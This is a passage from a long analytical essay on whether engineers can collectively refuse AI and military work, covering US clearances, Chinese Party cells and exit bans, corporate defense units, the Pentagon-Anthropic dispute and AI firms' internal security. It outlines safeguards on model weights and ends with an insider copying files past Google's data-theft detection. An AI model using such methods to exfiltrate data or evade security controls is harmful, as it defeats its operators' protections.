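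Judge Amir Ali applied similar reasoning that December in the case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Trump had revoked Zaid's clearance, and Ali blocked the revocation with an injunction due to take effect in January 2026. But he left agencies free to revoke it through their normal process for their own reasons.

These rulings would give limited help to an engineer who objects to a project. A judge may step in if a president announces that he is punishing a critic, but *Egan* makes it very hard to challenge the result if a security office opens an individual case against the same person over a late travel report or a breach of need-to-know. Continuous vetting regularly turns up small problems like these, so an agency that wanted a reason to act against the engineer would often be able to find one.

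### Could managers find objectors before they organize?

Employers have tried to predict collective action. Business Insider reported in 2020 that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores on their risk of unionizing, using more than two dozen measures such as staff turnover and distance from a union office. Predicting which of 20 engineers will refuse is much harder than ranking stores, and nobody has shown that the Whole Foods scores were accurate.

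Monitoring cleared staff may be getting easier. Agencies already have the right to collect the content of chats and emails on classified networks. The main obstacle used to be that nobody had time to read it all, but current AI models can read and summarize text for very little money. A manager could probably get a usable list of everyone who had expressed moral doubts about a project in writing. There is no public evidence that any US agency has done this.

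Even a mediocre list of likely refusers could make a veto much less likely. In the earlier illustration with 20 engineers, finding one in three of the likely refusers and replacing them with people who would comply would cut the chance of a veto from 76 percent to about 37 percent. Replacing two in three would cut it to about 4 percent. Managers would also lose some willing engineers to false alarms, which is a serious loss on a project that is short of talent.

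Monitoring might also discourage collective refusal even if it never identifies an objector. Staff who know that their employer records their keystrokes have at least as much reason to watch what they say as federal employees did under the loyalty program, and objectors who never discuss their doubts with each other can't refuse together. This effect seems more likely than successful prediction, but it is harder to measure because staff may be silent out of fear or because they have no objections.

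Monitoring would help least against a sudden refusal to work. When the Gray Board ruled against Oppenheimer in 1954, 282 people at Los Alamos signed a petition within a day. Software could have identified the signers a few hours earlier, but managers would still have had to find 282 replacements if the signers had stopped work.

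## Communist Party cells and secrecy controls in Chinese technology firms

Most large private technology firms in China have a Communist Party cell, which has no equivalent in the US clearance system. Party rules let the cell direct its members and lead the firm's trade union, so it could discourage a collective refusal. No public case shows a cell doing this to engineers. Since 2025 officials have also reportedly restricted foreign travel by some AI staff, which makes refusing riskier because it closes off jobs abroad.

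### The three-member rule

Article 30 of the Party constitution (English text in China Daily, 2023) requires any workplace with three or more full Party members to form a Party organization. A higher Party body must approve the organization's creation or closure and the election of its secretary, so a company's managers can't close a cell on their own.

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, requires companies to provide the conditions a Party organization needs for its activities. An earlier version of the law contained the same duty. The 2023 revision gave Party organizations in state-funded companies a leading role in major decisions but did not extend that role to private firms.

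The Party barred owners of private firms from membership in 1989 and dropped that rule only in 2002, according to *An Organizational Weapon for Whom?*, a study of Party branches inside one private company. In 2012 the Party's personnel department called for cells to "comprehensively cover" the private sector, and the Party has since sent advisers to firms without cells, Asia Times reports.

### What a cell does in a private firm

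A cell holds study sessions on Party doctrine, recruits new members and passes information between the company and officials. It can recommend talented people for promotion, though in a private firm it has no formal power to appoint managers or overrule the board. The Party constitution tasks it with guiding and overseeing the firm's compliance with the law. The cell also leads the trade union and promotes "unity and cohesion" among staff.

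Two of these tasks affect whether staff can exercise a veto. A union led by the Party lacks the independence that Gene Sharp thought an organization needs to sustain a refusal. Cells must also regularly find out what people think of the Party's work and attend to their "political thinking". A secretary who does this well might hear about discontent among engineers before managers do.

Party members are under tighter discipline than their colleagues. They must follow majority decisions even when they disagree. A member who fails to do assigned Party work for six months without good reason is treated as having given up membership. The heaviest penalty is expulsion, which the member can appeal.

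An engineer who turns down an assignment doesn't automatically break a Party rule, because assignments normally come from a manager rather than the Party. For the refusal to be a violation, the Party cell would have to adopt the project as a Party task or treat the refusal as a political offense. The cell has no disciplinary power over engineers who are not Party members.

A cell could still weaken a veto by influencing only its own members. Suppose 6 of the 20 engineers in the earlier illustration are Party members who never refuse, while each of the other 14 refuses with probability 0.3. The chance that at least 5 refuse falls from 76 percent to about 42 percent. This calculation assumes perfect obedience, which is probably unrealistic because people often join the Party to help their careers.

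### How common cells are

Estimates of the share of private firms with Party cells differ widely. The Party reported cells in 73 percent of private firms in 2017, according to Mainstream Weekly. Asia Times cites figures from the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, an official business association, that put the share at 48 percent in 2018, up from 27 percent in 2002.

Both numbers look much too high for private firms as a whole. The Party's 73 percent corresponded to about 1.88 million firms, but Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China had more than 27 million private firms, which would make the share about 7 percent. The official figure presumably counts only firms above a certain size. Joint branches, each covering several firms, may also inflate it.

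The three-member rule explains why a firm's size matters so much. About 7 percent of China's population belongs to the Party. If a firm's staff joined at that rate, a firm of 20 would have a 16 percent chance of employing at least three members, while a firm of 100 would have a 97 percent chance.

Large technology firms are very likely to have Party cells. Mainstream Weekly reports that more than 92 percent of the 500 largest private enterprises host one, and that companies listed on domestic exchanges have been required to have one since 2018. MacroPolo names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the companies with Party organizations. It also claims that cells spread from under 30 percent of private firms to 73 percent in the decade to 2024, but this doesn't fit the other figures.

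The best documents on particular firms are older. Huawei and ZTE, two makers of telecommunications equipment, acknowledged their Party committees to the US House Intelligence Committee, which published its findings in 2012. ZTE gave the House committee a list of 19 members of its Party committee, at least two of whom sat on the company's board. Most counts of Party cells at other technology firms come from company publicity or Party media, and few are recent.

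### State shareholdings with special rights

A Party cell owns no shares, and its secretary doesn't automatically get a board seat. The state has separately bought small stakes with special rights in some internet companies. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that a fund linked to the internet regulator had taken 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary.

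These stakes seem to be mainly about online content. A state-appointed director can question executives and vote on the subsidiary's plans, but has no direct authority over engineers. Members of a party cell work alongside the engineers, but the cell can't outvote the board. A government that wanted to force a project through could use the director to press the company and the cell to watch for resistance among the staff. It is not clear that officials have coordinated them this way.

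### Control or ceremony?

The Party says it aims to bring companies closer to the state. According to Sixth Tone (2021), it sees itself as having a mission for the whole nation and needs local organizations to carry it out. On this view, even cells that seem dull matter, because they give the Party an existing network to use when it wants something done.

A more skeptical view is that many cells are ceremonial or useful mainly to the company. In some private firms the owner serves as Party secretary or deputy secretary, so the cell hardly constrains the owner. A firm may also keep an active cell to show loyalty and get better access to officials.

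The best evidence for the skeptics comes from company charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, studied a 2015 policy requiring state-owned enterprises to write the Party's role into their charters. Between 2015 and 2018, about 10 percent of listed state-owned firms failed to comply, while nearly 6 percent of listed private firms voluntarily adopted some of the provisions. These private firms tended to have politically connected directors or chief executives, according to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

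Few private firms would have volunteered to amend their charters if the provisions had given the Party power that their owners feared. About 99 percent of the firms that amended their charters included a promise to follow the Party constitution, but that promise reveals little about who makes decisions. Some state-owned firms, however, did give the Party real authority.

Other researchers have found that private firms with a Party branch are more likely to sign labor contracts and offer stable jobs. That could be because of the branch, or because larger and better-run firms are more likely to have one. In *Party control and corporate labour investment*, Huang and Yang (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by using the 2018 rule for listed companies as a natural experiment. They found a significant effect on employment decisions, so the branches probably have some real influence.

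None of this shows that cells control what engineers are willing to build. Huang and Yang studied hiring, and *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance* (2022) used a 2006 survey to study only benefits and performance. A secure contract might even help an engineer who objects to an assignment, since it makes dismissal harder. Researchers would need to compare how often staff turn down assignments at similar firms with strong and weak cells to learn whether cells suppress refusals, and no company is likely to share those records.

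### The State Secrets Law

Staff who handle state secrets face much more specific rules, whether or not they belong to the Party. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in February 2024, defines a state secret as a matter affecting national security and interests that only a limited group may know for a limited time, according to JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026), a Japanese translation. The law also places secrecy work under the Party's leadership. Employers with state secrets must set up a secrecy office or put someone in charge of secrecy work, an arrangement similar to the first departments of Soviet institutes.

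The law divides these staff into three classes. It does not fix the length of the waiting period after they leave, but official guidance generally uses these ranges:

| Class of staff | Secrets they usually handle | Usual waiting period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Top secret | 3–5 years |
| Important | Highly secret | 2–3 years |
| General | Secret | 1–2 years |

An employer must vet people before appointing them to such a post. Candidates need good character and good "political qualities", and they must complete training and sign a secrecy pledge. An official can reject a likely objector more easily under the political test than under anything in SEAD 4, the US standard for clearances.

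They also need permission to go abroad. Officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major harm to national interests. During the waiting period, former staff may not take jobs or leave the country in breach of the secrecy rules. The law provides for compensation when secrecy limits someone's rights.

These rules make it harder to resign in protest. A Chinese engineer who leaves a core post may have to wait up to five years before traveling freely or joining certain employers, whereas an American engineer who leaves secret work has to keep the secrets for life but can usually start another job the next day. The waiting period is meant to protect secrets and applies equally to people who leave for better pay, but it also weakens the threat to quit.

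Most engineers at a private AI company probably don't hold posts in these classes, because most commercial models are not state secrets. The law would apply to those working on secret government contracts. The number of private AI staff it covers is not public.

### Passports and travel advice in 2025

Reports of travel limits on AI staff at private companies appeared soon after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* cites a March 1 *Wall Street Journal* report that authorities had advised AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States and other Western countries. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris the month before, though possibly for other reasons.

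*The Information* then reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of some employees, including research staff. Firstpost notes that the story relied on three unnamed sources. This was reportedly to protect trade secrets and possibly state secrets. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. If the company did, High-Flyer may have been worried mainly about rivals hiring its researchers.

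### Manus and the exit rules of 2026

Meta bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion in 2025. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two Manus founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both had already moved to Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

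Three people told the *Financial Times* about the exit ban, but the outcome of the dispute is public. In April regulators ordered Meta and Manus to undo the sale, and in August Manus announced that it would resume independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Within days the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing planned to lift the ban. Xiao told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, a Hong Kong report in 信報. The timing suggests that officials used the ban as leverage over the sale, though they may simply have wanted the founders available during the review.

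In July 2026 the government published new exit rules, which took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text and a translation. Article 4 lets officials stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have violated export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits bans for two other kinds of offense to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for technology violations. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if an explanation could affect national security.

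CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis from a Japanese export control center, concludes that the rules give a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one on the Manus founders, even without a specific violation. That goes further than the technology clause, which requires a violation. But a 2012 exit law already let the government stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security, so officials did not strictly need the new rules.

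The new rules add no general requirement that engineers get approval before leaving China, according to *841 号令深度解读* by the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026). China's internet regulator assured the public that the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that separate investment rules, in force since July 1, restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders.

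### Approval for engineers and their families

The broadest controls are the least documented. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to people who asked for anonymity, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to its report *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026). Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* says the sources did not specify how many people or which roles the restrictions might cover. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the restrictions as informal and says firms were asking senior researchers to hand in their passports.

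On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the restrictions now covered some family members. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family.

Several news organizations have carried these stories, but most repeat Bloomberg, so together they should count as only one or two sets of unnamed sources. The reports are still fairly believable because they fit the published rules and the Manus case, and because China has long restricted travel by executives of state-owned firms and scientists in sensitive fields.

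An engineer barred from leaving China by travel controls can still resign, but has fewer places to go. The engineer also has more to lose by annoying officials if those officials decide whether the engineer's children may travel. The controls also keep skilled people in the country, where a company can hire them to replace someone who refuses to work. But Bloomberg suggested that the policy may push ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). If many leave before they become valuable enough to restrict, Chinese firms will eventually have fewer replacements.

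### Has a cell ever stopped a refusal?

No public case shows a Party cell preventing engineers from refusing to work on a project, and there is no well-known case of engineers at a Chinese AI company trying to refuse. Cells may discourage objectors so early that outsiders never hear of them, but most engineers may also simply like the work or have ordinary fears of losing their jobs. Chinese companies and media also have little freedom to report a political dispute inside a strategic firm.

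A 2018 labor dispute shows how the Party's control of unions can affect workers. Workers at Jasic, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to form a union branch within the official system. The company fired several of the organizers, and police, rather than a Party cell, later detained dozens of workers and supporters. These were factory workers, who had little of the leverage that scarce engineers have.

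Software engineers came closer to collective action in March 2019, when anonymous organizers used GitHub, an American code-sharing site, to protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. More than 200,000 accounts endorsed the page within weeks. Several Chinese technology companies blocked the page in their browsers, but the campaign had already spread. The engineers objected to their hours, not to what they built, and the page did not organize a strike. Their employers' Party cells had evidently not kept them from finding each other, at least on a foreign website where they could stay anonymous.

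## Cleared defense units at technology companies and the engineers who choose them

Since 2018, American technology companies, which have no Party cells, have kept objectors from blocking military work by putting secret contracts into separate units staffed with cleared people who want to be there. An engineer who objects can look for another job inside the company or leave. This approach works well against petitions but less well when the objectors are the people who build the AI models, because the cleared units need them.

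### After Project Maven

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. After these protests, Google said in June that it would not renew the contract. The project continued, and other companies, including Palantir, took over the work.

Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers refused that year to build an "air gap", which physically separates a network from all others. Google needed it to compete for secret military contracts, but managers postponed the feature. Nine people could delay a whole line of business, probably because Google had no separate group of willing engineers to give the job to.

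In 2022 Google created Google Public Sector, a subsidiary that sells to the US government. Google now offers an air-gapped version of its cloud, which runs with no connection to the internet or to the rest of Google. Amazon had opened a cloud for Top Secret work in 2014, with the CIA as its first customer, and Microsoft opened one in 2021. Cleared staff run the classified networks, and an engineer without a clearance can't log in to see what the customer is doing.

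In October 2018, while bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, Microsoft acknowledged in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that some employees might not want to work on certain projects. It said it supported "talent mobility" and would help these employees look for openings elsewhere in the company, but it did not promise anyone a transfer.

Letting engineers opt out of military work helps only those who know what they are working on. In February 2019 Microsoft employees protested against a contract to adapt HoloLens, the company's augmented-reality headset, for soldiers. They pointed out that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed, expecting architects and surgeons to use it. Those engineers had no military project to opt out of when they did that work. Microsoft kept the contract despite the protest.

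In June 2025 the Army commissioned four senior technologists as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on adopting commercial technology. General Groves gave up on commissioning the Los Alamos scientists when they objected, but the Army needed only four people for Detachment 201 and picked ones who were keen. An engineer at Meta or OpenAI who was thinking of refusing military work could reasonably expect an executive who had joined the unit to disapprove.

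### Why a petition doesn't reach the unit

Engineers who dislike military work avoid defense units, transfer out of them, or quit. Those who like it volunteer, and the company hires more people from the military and defense contractors, many of whom already hold clearances. The need-to-know rule then keeps colleagues elsewhere in the company from learning enough to object to specific work.

Suppose that 60 percent of a company's engineers would refuse a military project and that, as in the earlier illustration, 5 refusals in a team of 20 are enough to stop the work. If managers picked the team at random, a veto would be practically certain. If the team were volunteers who each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of a veto would be about 0.3 percent, even though opinion in the company hadn't changed. A company with 10,000 engineers would also have almost 4,000 other willing people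 to draw on, though some would have to wait for a clearance.

In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's AI model, for classified work. Google signed the deal a day later, according to The Next Web. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, or around 0.5 percent of the roughly 190,000 people at Google's parent company, compared with nearly 5 percent for the Maven letter.

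Separate units are only part of the explanation. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists staff used to organize. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, added that many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal or even the letter because Google never clearly told them. This silence kept staff uninformed much as compartmentalization does, without requiring clearances.

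Employees who object may be more likely to succeed when the company would have to build a weapon itself. The Next Web reports that Google dropped out of a $100 million drone swarm contest in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. It isn't publicly known how much staff opinion influenced that review.

### What the unit still needs from everyone else

The Pentagon is buying access to Google's commercial models, which people without clearances build and improve. A Google engineer can therefore stay out of the defense unit and still contribute to whatever it does. The DeepMind researcher worried that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help harm people. But uncleared staff also have some leverage, because the cleared unit would have nothing new to deploy if enough of them stopped working on the models.

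That leverage works slowly because of how AI models are updated. In a lawsuit by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. If every Anthropic engineer resigned, the Pentagon's copy would keep working, but it would fall behind, which could matter within months in such a fast-moving field. An appeals court made the same point when it ruled that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

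Refusing to work on the next Gemini or Claude is also a much bigger step than refusing to work on Maven, because it would mean stopping the company's main product, which ordinary customers use too. Someone who objects only to the military share of the work would probably hesitate.

Cleared units can lack expertise as well as models. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain sensitive but unclassified Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands, often without the skill to understand them. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report.

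### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was a closed project, and what people inside and outside it knew is unusually well documented. The project did not involve American clearances, but it had its own team of engineers and a walled-off area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle to discuss moving secret data into Azure. From 2022 the unit used Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to *‘A million calls an hour’*, an August 2025 Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and 11 sources. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch data centers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged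 to other units. Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped the military prepare airstrikes.

The investigators pieced together who knew what:

| People at Microsoft | What they knew |
| --- | --- |
| Nadella | Internal notes record his support for moving "sensitive workloads". Microsoft says he attended for ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. |
| Engineers on the project | They understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. They had instructions not to mention Unit 8200 by name. |
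| Some staff in Israel | They appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. |
| Reviewers whom the company hired in early 2025 | They reported "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. |

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* quotes an intelligence source who said that Microsoft's staff were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". According to the article, some of the engineers had themselves served in Unit 8200, which made the collaboration "much easier". An engineer with that background is less likely to object to the work than a randomly chosen colleague. Microsoft denied that the project was secret and said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians.

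Microsoft's first review apparently relied on assurances from its staff in Israel. Executives in the United States later began to doubt those assurances, according to Arab News, which cites the Guardian. Employees had protested for months without getting the services cut off. One interrupted a speech by Nadella in May 2025, and the company fired several of the protesters that summer.

The Guardian published its findings on August 6. Microsoft opened a second review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some of the services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that the reviewers had searched Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, but not the customer's data, for privacy reasons. They found support for parts of the story, including the Dutch storage and the use of AI services. He credited the Guardian's reporting because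 some of its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access".

Microsoft canceled some subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, but kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF complained that the company still hadn't said exactly which services it had suspended. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left that month after the inquiry, and Microsoft France took over his office, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

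The leak achieved in seven weeks what open protest had not, although the protests may have made the leak harder for Smith to ignore. But Unit 8200 seems to have lost little. It apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft had finished its review, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

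### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Managers at Google and Microsoft mostly carried on despite employees' objections, but at Anthropic the managers themselves refused. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

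In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic executives on February 24, 2026, that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" his department. If they did not agree within three days, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

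Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work the same day.

Anthropic's veto was weaker than Hegseth's language suggests. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could still control how it trained the next version and whether it supplied one.

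The Pentagon also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Major Harold Hering had similarly lost his place in missile training for asking about an order he had not refused.

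Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, DC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A 2010 provision on military supply chains | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, even with good motives |
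| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |

The 2018 law defines risk more broadly, so the two decisions can stand together and the second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

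The Pentagon found it harder to replace Claude than to sign up its replacement. It allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael still emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. A supplier with the best product evidently keeps some leverage even after the government blacklists it.

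Other companies still have good reason to avoid Anthropic's position. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict government use of their AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In 2018, Google's managers could give in to their staff and lose only one contract, but now they can answer a petition by pointing to what happened to Anthropic.

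### Do cleared company engineers check the customer or work for it?

OpenAI gives its own cleared staff an explicit role in classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the main terms are:

- The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes.
- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI controls the safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses.
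- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought.
- Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the current versions of those rules, even if officials later relax them.

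OpenAI added the explicit ban on domestic surveillance on March 2, three days after it made the deal. Employees had criticized the agreement, customers had boycotted ChatGPT and, Nolan reports, at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". So protest changed a contract for classified work, but the Pentagon still got OpenAI's models, and the boycott may have mattered more to OpenAI than the staff's objections did.

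The engineers OpenAI sends to the Pentagon are fairly clearly part of the customer's workforce, because their job is to make the models useful to it. The safety researchers could be a check if they can see enough of what the Pentagon does and act on it. OpenAI seems better placed to see this than Anthropic was, because it runs the classifiers itself. The monitoring software in the government version of Claude recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read.

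The second point is more doubtful. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but the published terms don't give individual researchers the power to halt a task. Researchers are also paid by a company that wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The government decides who has a clearance and a need-to-know, so it could drop a researcher who kept objecting and ask OpenAI to send someone else.

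A researcher who saw the Pentagon cross one of OpenAI's red lines would be in much the same position as Roy Woodruff at Livermore, free to complain to superiors but not to publish classified details. The researcher also could not share those details with the uncleared colleagues who could withhold the next model.

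## Vetting and secrecy inside AI companies

Most people at frontier AI companies have no government clearance, so the companies vet staff and protect secrets under their own rules. They have tightened those rules since 2024, after a theft at Google, an alleged bugging at OpenAI and years of complaints from OpenAI employees about weak security. The rules had not kept staff from organizing by July 2026, when more than a thousand of them signed a letter calling for slower AI development. That October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, which may discourage another such letter more than compartmentalization has.

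### Vetting without the government's files

With an applicant's written consent, a private employer can check criminal records, education and past jobs. It can't search intelligence files, and US law bars most private employers from screening applicants with a polygraph. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people had sought jobs there under false identities and warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they join. Checks at hiring may miss an applicant who uses a stolen identity, and they can't detect pressure that starts later.

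The companies have also brought in people with government experience. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own employees. The skills used to find spies can also be used to identify employees who talk to reporters.

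### Guarding weights and guarding ideas

The companies have published most about how they protect model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. OpenAI had described a similar approval rule in a 2024 post about its research infrastructure.

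Limiting copying speed protects model weights because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to copy it. But a new training method may fit on a few pages, and a good engineer can remember it. To protect algorithms, a company has to limit who learns about them.

Anthropic's 2025 standard was not designed to stop "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the model weights or can request it. These people are probably among the hardest to replace, so they would matter most in a collective refusal.

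Much of what outsiders know about compartments comes from the press. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had kept work on its o1 model in an "information tent". Staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office, a rule similar to the need-to-know rule in government.

| Measure | Company | How outsiders know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by more than one person for access to weights | Anthropic, OpenAI | Company documents |
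| Limits on the speed of outgoing data | Anthropic | Company document |
| Separate, restricted storage for the most sensitive code | OpenAI | Company statement to reporters |
| Personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic | Company statement to reporters |
| "Tented" office areas and turnstiles | OpenAI | Press, from an unnamed source |
| A building that other staff can't enter, where even senior vice presidents need approval to visit | Meta | Press, from an unnamed source |

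A published policy isn't proof that a company follows it, and the documents rarely give enough detail for an outsider to check.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 he copied confidential files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which evaded Google's software for detecting data theft. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile he discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

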